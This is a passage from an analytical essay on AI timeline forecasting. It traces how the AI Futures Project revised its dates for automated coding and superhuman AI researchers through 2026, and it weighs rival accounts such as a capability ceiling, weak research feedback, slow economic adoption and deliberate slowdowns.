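Lifland's much stricter requirement adds more than two years to the forecast on the ordinary exponential but less than eight months on the accelerating curve. A forecaster who chooses the accelerating curve has therefore largely decided the date, however difficult she thinks the milestone is.

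A computational physicist who went through the code in mid-2025 criticized this curve most. He found it remarkable that the forecasters had allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure, one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland corrected this in a June revision. Someone else had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This moved the median to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

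The critic also thought the evidence for this curve was weak. METR's doubling time had recently shortened, but that could have been a one-time change to a faster constant rate. The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training. He replied that this counted against acceleration, because shorter waits make progress measured by release dates look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to delete the argument.

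Lifland had already adjusted the model's forecast using his own judgement. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he published a median of 2030 because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he didn't know about. In August 2026 he wrote in AI Futures Project's update that he was glad he had made the adjustment and that 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later he expected an AI more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027. The superhuman coder had not arrived when he praised the adjustment, so he was only comparing one forecast with another.

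### A better model with later dates

In December 2025 the group replaced this model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements since April had moved the group's median forecast for full coding automation roughly three to five years later, mainly because the new model better represents how AI automates AI research. The group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

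Most of this structural revision came from rethinking the model rather than from disappointing news about AI, though someone who saw only the dates might have concluded that AI progress had slowed by years. The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's. Kokotajlo told a reader in a reply under the December post that his change was "more like from 2027 to 2029". Lifland's median went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone.

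In the same reply on AI Futures Project's site, Kokotajlo said he was eager to compare the model with real-world data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation. That comparison would test the group's main change, and he described it almost a year before METR published its report on Anthropic.

### April 2026: the same model with new numbers

The next revision mostly changed parameters. In AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had switched to METR's new task set and added results for three recent models. They also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three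 years to one.

The shorter doubling time probably had a larger effect than the lower requirement. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes to three working years takes about 13.7 doublings. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves almost 21 months. Reducing the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months. The group's model includes other factors, so these savings don't add up exactly to Kokotajlo's revision.

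Some of the faster doubling may have come from the new task set. Costa's rough conversion between METR's two versions turns a doubling time of 5.5 months on the old scale into about 4.6 months on the new one, with no change in how fast AI is improving. That difference is close to the full change Lifland made. But if the conversion holds, the group should also have raised the horizon required for an Automated Coder when it switched scales, and Kokotajlo instead lowered his estimate of it.

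### August 2026: three ways to date an Automated Coder

By August the group was less comfortable relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about how fast the trend would accelerate. The group added two methods, one based on coding uplift and one on the leading company's revenue. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the group gave the most weight to uplift.

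All three methods set the same quantity in the model, the effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. For the revenue method, for example, the forecasters observed that AI companies' revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch index. They extended that relationship and guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it reached the milestone. They expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they assumed it would be five to seven times a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

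The medians had moved as follows by then. The figures for August come from Lifland and colleagues, who also published Brendan Halstead's first forecast.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | About 2027 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
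| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The medians don't show how much the forecasters differed in confidence. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland still gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, so his forecast also allowed for an early date.

The three methods gave similar dates, but their overlapping inputs and the group's choice of values could both have contributed to that. The group acknowledged that it might have subconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his.

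The August update also included adjustments based on judgement. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he reduced these to 60% and 80%. He published both sets of figures, so readers will eventually be able to judge the model and his adjustment separately.

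Halstead also mentioned research taste, the ability to judge which research directions and experiments are worth pursuing. The model did not use it to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Halstead took that as a sign that automated coding might come sooner. In November, research taste became central to the group's forecasts.

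### Extrapolating uplift from 2 to 20

The simplified uplift model has only three inputs, so its date is easy to check. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast software engineers work. The model therefore assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19:

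log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, this gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time has very different effects:

| Change | Arrival |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | End of April 2030 |

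The required uplift of 32 comes from the median case of the group's full model. Using it delays the date by less than four months, so the forecasters don't need to know that threshold very precisely. An error about the current uplift can matter much more. The 1.04 is Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, which he took from a METR study that probably underestimated uplift. The 4 comes from the survey of Anthropic staff that Redwood Research found hard to believe. The milestone dates these two values produce are about two and a half years apart.

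The doubling time also depends on surveys at Anthropic. Reported uplift there rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling roughly every two months. Part of that rise came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought the trend was slower.

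If employees always overestimate their extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. But the earlier figure was the median for thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one was a geometric mean from a different survey. Some of the apparent growth may come from those differences.

A reader raised a more basic objection under the August update, that making human programmers faster by any amount does not show that AI can work without them. An AI might make every engineer twenty times as productive and still produce nothing useful if nobody told it what the software was for. An Automated Coder has to do the whole job. Uplift is good evidence of progress towards that if the remaining human tasks disappear gradually, but it could keep rising past 20 without an Automated Coder if one essential task stays with humans.

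Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple extrapolation. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks and research speeds up.

### The November update

METR's report then provided data close to what Kokotajlo had wanted, and it led the group to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. The December model had pushed full coding automation back by years, largely because it predicted less of this kind of speed-up. If METR is right, the original scenario was more accurate on this point than the model that replaced it.

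Lifland and colleagues first ran the existing model many times, drawing the parameters at random each time from the ranges they had already chosen. Each run produced a simulated history of AI, with a speed-up for November 2026 and a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They then kept only the histories whose speed-up matched the estimate of 1.7. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have had a speed-up at least that large. This method applies Bayes' rule by elimination, because parameter values that often produce the observed result are kept more often than the others.

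In the remaining histories, the median date for a SAR is February 2027. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. AI therefore needs less improvement before it can do without human researchers, and in these histories automation also speeds up each further improvement.

The group then added an estimate that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the median later, even though a speed-up of 1.2 also means that AI was accelerating research. With this estimate, the extra speed rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling every 3.3 months. The histories that matched November alone had typically grown more steeply. In a history that stood at 1.1 in May, for example, the extra speed would have risen sevenfold, doubling every 2.1 months. If both trends continued, progress would reach three times its normal speed after about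 five more months in the slower history and just over three in the steeper one.

A single early observation changes the forecast considerably, and the estimate for May is no easier to verify than the one for November. In a post on the update, thezvi similarly argues that small differences in how fast something accelerates can dramatically change when it happens.

The group compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

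| Method | SAR date |
| --- | --- |
| Model filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that Anthropic's employees report | Mid-2028 |

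The extrapolation of research taste assumes that AI progress will not speed up any further, but it still gives a date in 2027 because recent progress has been faster than the historical rate. Someone who rejects the feedback loop entirely might therefore still expect a SAR fairly soon, if she accepts METR's measurement and the group's view of how much research taste a SAR needs.

All the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. None of them simply adopted February 2027, so they again used judgement to choose between methods whose dates differed by more than a year.

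This revision depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3, AI's 80% share of the increase would give a speed-up of only 1.24, which is much less surprising given the model's forecast. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR also recalculated the speed-up under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions and got values from 1.1 to 2.9. Filtering for a speed-up of 1.7 removes most of this uncertainty from the result. The group could have kept histories across the whole range and given more weight to the values METR thought more likely.

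The group may also have reacted late. thezvi points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Others had expected less. Greenblatt, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The forecasters could reasonably distrust a company's claim about itself until outsiders had examined it. But if they thought in September that METR would probably confirm the claim, they should have moved their dates at least part of the way then.

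### Why the model missed it

The group looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion. One leading candidate was that AI coding just below the level of an Automated Coder already speeds up research more than the model assumed, which would allow large gains well before full automation. The group also inferred that recent points on the Epoch index each raised uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did. If so, the relationship between capability and uplift is not constant, and giving it a single new value would not fix the model for long.

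The filtered model can't test this explanation because it contains only histories that the old equations can produce. It can reproduce the surprise only through unusual parameter values, such as better research taste. If the real cause is a mechanism missing from the equations, the surviving histories match November for the wrong reason and may be a poor guide to 2027. They also come from the model's extreme cases, which the forecasters had less reason to check carefully.

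After the surprise, forecasters should give more weight to any model that had assigned it a higher probability. If a rival model had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 20% chance, and the group's model had given it less than 4%, the odds of the rival against the group's model should rise at least fivefold. A forecaster who had put 10% on the rival and 90% on the group's model should now put at least 36% on the rival.

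This assumes that the speed-up really happened. Suppose instead that METR's evidence would point to a speed-up of 1.7 or more 60% of the time when the true value is that high, and 10% of the time when it isn't. The chance of seeing such evidence is then 12% under the group's model, if we accept its 4% figure, and 20% under the rival. The evidence multiplies the rival's odds by only about 1.7, which raises its probability from 10% to about 16%. The error rates are invented, but they show how doubts about a measurement can reduce strong evidence against a model to modest evidence.

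A rival model must also have made its prediction beforehand. After November, anyone can write equations that give a speed-up of 1.7 a high probability, so a model written then deserves very little credit for fitting that one number. It needs independent support, such as a correct forecast of the next observation or a good account of how AI affected research at other companies.

### What happens to a single slower pace

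In August the group had still described AI as following *AI 2027* at about 75% speed. To compare the scenario with METR's report, the group reconstructed the scenario's trend with a later model. It found that overall progress in the scenario reaches 1.7 times its historical rate around April 2027, 24 months after the scenario was published. At 75% speed, this would have taken 32 months, until December 2027. The group's estimate for reaching that rate is November 2026, thirteen months earlier.

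The order of events has probably changed as well as the pace, since a uniform slowdown could not produce this result. In *AI 2027*, the speed-up in AI research reaches 1.7 about a month after the superhuman coder arrives. At Anthropic, it seems to have reached that level while AI was still mainly assisting human researchers. If so, AI is speeding up AI research as the scenario predicted, but with less automation than it assumed would be needed.

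Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50% time horizon on easily and cheaply checked software tasks was about twenty times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times as long. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon appeared to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. He did not think this second gap was growing quickly, though Naam did in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

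A forecaster can keep the scenario's general account and give each part its own speed, but she then has to decide which parts drive the others, because an average speed can't date the remaining events. In *AI 2027*, automated research drives most of what happens from 2027 on, so an early speed-up there should bring later technical events forward even if consumer products or public attention lag behind. That speed-up does not by itself bring precautions forward. Security at the leading companies was already behind the scenario in August, and in November Lifland and colleagues warned that China would probably be able to steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) built in the near future.

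## Telling a delay from a different trajectory

Any late event can be called a delay if nobody has said what a different trajectory would look like. *AI 2027* describes a feedback loop in AI research that soon changes the world outside the laboratory as well. In rival accounts, current methods may stop improving, they may keep improving without ever producing that feedback loop, or AI may improve quickly while the economy takes decades to absorb it. On any of these paths, some of the scenario's events could be running late in 2026, so a forecaster has to look for observations on which the accounts differ.

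### A ceiling on current methods

Over the last decade, developers made most of their progress by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Performance rose so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws. But *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), stresses that these laws describe past data and don't guarantee that a larger model will be more useful.

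One possible limit is data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the public stock of good human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Another is the computing power needed for reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models. In this method, a model attempts a hard problem many times and developers reward the attempts that reach the right answer. Wiblin explains that an attempt can run to hundreds of pages, yet the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. He reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as training on text.

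The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, cannot sense it, and cannot plan. He proposes a system that learns abstract representations by observing the world rather than by predicting the next word. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, doubts the whole family of methods behind today's AI.

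LeCun's position is compatible with human-level AI arriving fairly soon. He has said it will take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. If his approach produced it in 2033, many of today's timeline forecasts would look accurate even though the trajectory forecasts behind them were wrong.

Some sceptics add that current systems cannot invent whatever should replace them. This claim conflicts most directly with *AI 2027* because, if it is true, automating today's research would only speed up work in the wrong direction.

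The case for a ceiling is far from proven, and companies have so far found a replacement for each method that stopped producing gains. Hobbs and colleagues cite studies in which models formed and combined abstract concepts, although models still reason unreliably on problems unlike their training data. If there is a ceiling, scores on unfamiliar kinds of problem should flatten even while spending on training keeps rising. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, but the largest runs in early 2026 cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

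### Faster research that doesn't feed on itself

A company can automate much of its research and gain surprisingly little speed. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work instantly, while people do the rest no faster than before. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − a)

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Automating the last tenth of the work therefore matters more than automating the first nine tenths. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over that last tenth within years and progress to then accelerate dramatically. On the rival account, some of it will depend on people or slow experiments for a long time. Wiblin points out that AI companies do much more than software engineering, so even free and instant coding might only move the bottleneck to their other work.

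Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each generation of AI makes research 30% faster but the next generation takes 20% more research than the last, each generation arrives in 1.2/1.3, or 92%, of the time the previous one took, and progress accelerates. If the next generation takes 40% more research instead, each one takes 1.4/1.3, or 108%, of the previous time, and progress slows even though AI keeps making researchers faster. Wiblin warns that a company whose AI writes 95% of its code may need all that help just to keep up its old pace. Kokotajlo's group left the growing difficulty of research out of its first model, and he says that including it moved the group's dates one to two years later.

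Sarma and colleagues describe an extreme version in which superintelligence arrives a decade or more after AI that can do all AI research. This differs from what people usually call a gradual takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one year. Such a takeoff is gradual only compared with an overnight explosion, and it still requires strong feedback.

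The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of a more ordinary path. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as *AI 2027*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think a system as capable and adaptable as top humans can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because its developers would need to learn from its use in the real world, and that this sets the pace of development. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both groups published in Asterisk in November 2025, quotes them as acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

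METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't show which account is right, because a single jump in speed is compatible with both. Suppose a capability index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30. If the new speed stays constant, the index gains 15 points over the next six months. If the speed instead keeps growing, doubling every year, the index gains 18. Ordinary variation between models could hide that three-point difference. After a full year, the gains would be 30 and 43 points, and a forecaster could probably tell them apart.

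She also has to check that the scoring method didn't cause the bend. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which new abilities no longer seemed to appear suddenly once the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

### Fast AI in a slow economy

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters often conflate. Capability begins when an AI system is first able to do a task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that capability into widely used products or routines. Societal transformation begins when the deployed capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or international politics on a large scale.

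Computer scientists mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 can therefore both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads more easily, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but reorganising a hospital around a chatbot is much harder than signing up for one.

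Those whom Sarma and colleagues call economic sceptics expect a long gap even if AI improves quickly. Companies have to settle who is liable for mistakes, satisfy regulators, retrain staff and rebuild their procedures, and some work also needs robots and factories. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. A manager who can't tell in advance which kind of task she has is right to move slowly.

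The opposing argument is that these comparisons no longer apply once AI is capable enough. Unlike an electric motor, a system that learns on the job and adapts to each organisation could remove many of the obstacles to its own adoption. Today's productivity figures can't test this argument because today's systems can't learn and adapt in this way.

During 2025, deployment seemed to be falling behind capabilities. Wiblin quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had. Deployment was faster than that in 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90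 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. The companies passed $100 billion by July. Yet Todd found no large effect on employment or GDP.

So AI capability and revenue can arrive earlier than a forecast predicted while economic transformation arrives late, as it would if the forecast was for a boom by 2026. Calling the boom delayed is reasonable at first. A forecaster can check whether that description still holds by tracking the gap between capability and adoption. Suppose AI reaches three successive levels of ability in 2026, 2027 and 2028. If businesses widely use them in 2029, 2030 and 2031, adoption is following capability three years behind. If they do so in 2029, 2032 and 2035, the gap grows from three years to five and then to seven. Adoption is then advancing more slowly than capability, and faster progress in the laboratory will not bring the boom forward by much.

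Waiting for a second and third date could take a decade, but there are earlier signs. According to the "productivity J-curve", one explanation for a slow start, companies first spend heavily on training, new software and reorganisation, and only later produce more. A forecaster therefore has some reason to keep predicting a boom if companies are making these investments, but not if they buy AI subscriptions and change nothing else for years. She should also state at the outset how long a lag she would accept, since she could otherwise cite the history of electricity to excuse forty years of waiting.

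A long adoption lag doesn't by itself contradict the technical part of *AI 2027*, where the decisive feedback loop, AI speeding up AI research, runs inside one company. But the lag could still stop that loop by cutting off its funding. Wiblin expects that by about 2032 the next leading model might cost $1 trillion or more to train, which investors are unlikely to pay unless AI has begun to replace human labour on a huge scale. A delay in adoption could therefore cause capability to plateau.

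### Which stage should prompt action

Sarma and colleagues use the stages to decide when governments should act. Governments should base security measures on capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. They can base jobs policies on layoffs, wages and productivity, but retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start before the layoffs come. They should continue to support research regardless of the forecasts.

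One of their triggers for rethinking long timelines is the automation of half of AI research. By the formula above, that would at most double the speed of research. Planners should re-examine their assumptions when it happens, but they can't tell from it whether a runaway acceleration has begun.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a threshold means even after AI has crossed it.

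### What the rival camps would accept as evidence

The joint statement began at a workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and found none. Both camps thought AI might outscore human experts on almost every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028. Both also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A forecaster who sees either outcome therefore learns little about which camp is right.

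The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do nearly everything people can do faster and more cheaply. By the statement's terms, if somebody develops and deploys such a system within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view has failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought such a system more likely than not by then, with medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033. They also thought AI would probably stop blundering on simple tasks within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected that to take much longer. If AI in 2036 still makes mistakes such as booking the wrong flights, that will count against the forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

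Those tests are slow. The camps promised to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner, but the statement doesn't contain any. Both camps did predict in it that automating parts of AI research would speed up the whole process "but not dramatically so", because something else would hold it back. Evidence from 2026 already casts doubt on that prediction. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year of the statement, with AI still mainly assisting people. Nobody had defined "dramatically", so both camps can dispute whether they were wrong.

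In a comment under the statement, a reader asked about a middle case in which AI does 60% to 70% of the work of AI research while people still supply the new ideas. This would make research at most two and a half to three and a third times as fast, and either camp could cite that outcome as support for its view. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview when committed to the other. That makes it more important to agree on measurements before the results come in.

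Hobbs and colleagues offer more concrete markers. They describe four possible states of AI in 2030 but assign them no probabilities, because they think the evidence is too weak to rule any out.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, unreliably | Give detailed instructions and check the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
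| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a month | Set general direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary |

Other markers besides task length are whether AI can keep learning from experience and cope with messy real situations. Even in a scenario where progress continues, AI still struggles with both in 2030. Wiblin also considers learning on the job important, because a new employee improves for months while an AI quickly stops getting better. An AI that clearly improved over its first months in a job would be strong evidence for the fastest scenario, but he saw little visible progress towards one in 2025.

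Late 2026 fits several of these scenarios at once. If Redwood Research's twentyfold ratio for easily checked software tasks still holds, METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 11.3 hours to 226, more than five working weeks. That reaches the level of "progress continues" four years early. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for everyday work at OpenAI falls short even of "progress stalls", although it uses a stricter success rate. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, warns that the future may combine elements of all its scenarios.

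### Where the readings disagree

This table compares a simple delay with the rival trajectories. The fourth column contains evidence from 2026, some of it from METR's partly redacted study.

| Observation | Expected path, only slower | Different trajectory | Evidence from 2026 | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of milestones | Same order as in the forecast | Some events come out of order or never | Research at Anthropic sped up while AI was still mainly assisting people | Against a simple delay, if METR is right |
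| Curvature of trends | Same curve, stretched out | Flattening under a ceiling; little further bend with weak feedback | Anthropic about twice as fast; OpenAI's horizon on everyday tasks growing slowly | Against a general ceiling so far; ambiguous on feedback |
| Whether indicators lag together | All late by a similar factor | Some early, others far behind | Revenue ahead of *AI 2027*; security and public attention behind | Against one common delay |
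| Strength of AI-driven research | Speed-up keeps growing as automation spreads | Automation spreads but the speed-up levels off | AI raised Anthropic's pace about 1.7 times, by the AI Futures estimate | Ambiguous until there are later measurements |
| Unfamiliar problems | Steady improvement | Scores flatten despite more spending | Apparent solutions to many open problems in mathematics | Against a ceiling in mathematics; ambiguous elsewhere |
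| Employment and output | Small effects until AI can do nearly everything | Small effects for decades | No large effects | Ambiguous, since both predict this for 2026 |

According to Todd, *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was making around $65 billion. A single slower pace can't explain both revenue above the forecast and the lack of movement in public attention.

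Employment may interest the public most, but it can't yet distinguish between these accounts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed in the joint statement that the world of early 2029 would probably look much as it does today, with people still employed to do most things, so the calm labour market of 2026 doesn't contradict their prediction. Employment would become informative if AI could do most office work and companies kept hiring people for it.

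Forecasters can also read too much into the evidence on curvature. Fast progress in 2026 counts against the view that AI had already reached a ceiling in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence against a ceiling that larger and costlier models might reach in 2028. A forecaster who had put 30% on a plateau before 2030 should lower that figure, but not to zero.

### How sceptics took the surprises of 2026

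A sceptic whose prediction fails has the same choices as a believer, except that she has to explain why something came early.

Mathematics was the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, the median estimate from more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though confirming the proof may take years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

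Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025 and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If the proofs hold up, Marcus was badly wrong, and so were many people who expected fast progress. Todd, who had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

How far a sceptic should revise her view depends on what she had claimed. Suppose she thought it 50% likely that current methods had a ceiling, and would have given these results a 2% chance if there was a ceiling and a 10% chance if there wasn't. Her 50% should fall to about 17%. If she had instead said that the ceiling applied only to work whose quality is hard to check, her 50% should stay where it is, because mathematics is easy to check and the results are about equally likely whether or not she is right. Hobbs and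 colleagues, using information up to October 2025, expected the fastest progress in fields where work is easy to check, and named mathematics as an example. A sceptic who said the same beforehand can count the 2026 results as a successful prediction, but one who adopts the distinction only now should say that she has changed her account.

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve, was about measurement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) credits the harness for the result.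 That is a fair objection to the 99.9% score, but it doesn't explain the 62.7% score, which was far above the best score of 0.5% when the test was released in March.

Narayanan and Kapoor had the least to explain, because ten months earlier they had signed the joint statement, which names ARC-AGI-3 among the benchmarks AI might soon saturate, and had said that high scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could do people's jobs. The results in mathematics are harder for them to explain, because the same statement predicts that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to "independently discover new science". If the proofs are correct, both camps may have been wrong about this, unless they don't count mathematics as science or they find that people guided the work more than it appears.

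Marcus and LeCun kept their broader positions. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He may well be right, and the ARC Prize Foundation didn't claim that it was, but that doesn't make his remark about mathematics correct. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. A high score on puzzles doesn't refute him, because he objects that these models don't understand the physical world and can't plan in it. His claim would be much easier to test if he named a task that needs those abilities and that he expects no language model to manage by, say, the end of 2028.

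## Pauses and policies that slow AI on purpose

If companies or governments deliberately hold AI back, a late milestone is not evidence of a ceiling on current methods or of weak feedback in AI research. A technical forecast avoids this problem by estimating when AI would reach the milestone if nobody slowed it down. A forecast of what will actually happen also has to account for how people respond to AI as it develops.

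The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if development continues unchecked, and 20% if governments slow it. If she thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, her overall probability is:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Someone who agrees with her about the technology but thinks a slowdown is 75% likely would say 30%. Readers who saw only the 50% and the 30% would mistake a disagreement about politics for one about AI.

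### The no-slowdown condition

Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the *AI 2027* forecasters' dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. The group's supplementary materials implied that they did. In its August update, AI Futures Project admitted that its members hadn't thought much about this in practice, and that some had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. From then on, all their dates would assume that things go "as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this more informative than guessing how likely various levels of slowdown were.

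The November forecasts use a slightly different condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and this wording makes it easier to hold forecasters to their predictions. A company that moves its best engineers to a shopping app isn't advancing AI research as fast as it could, but it isn't slowing it on purpose either. If automated research comes a year late because companies pursued consumer revenue, the November forecast is wrong, while someone defending the August one could say that its condition wasn't met.

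Either version isolates the technical question, which helps policymakers. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability whether a given action would change it. They recommend asking how timelines would differ under different policies. With one date for unrestricted development and another for development under a proposed law, a government can see how long the law would delay AI.

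If a slowdown happens, a forecast that assumed none can be tested only against an estimate, because nobody can observe when the milestone would have arrived without the slowdown.

### Scoring a forecast after a slowdown

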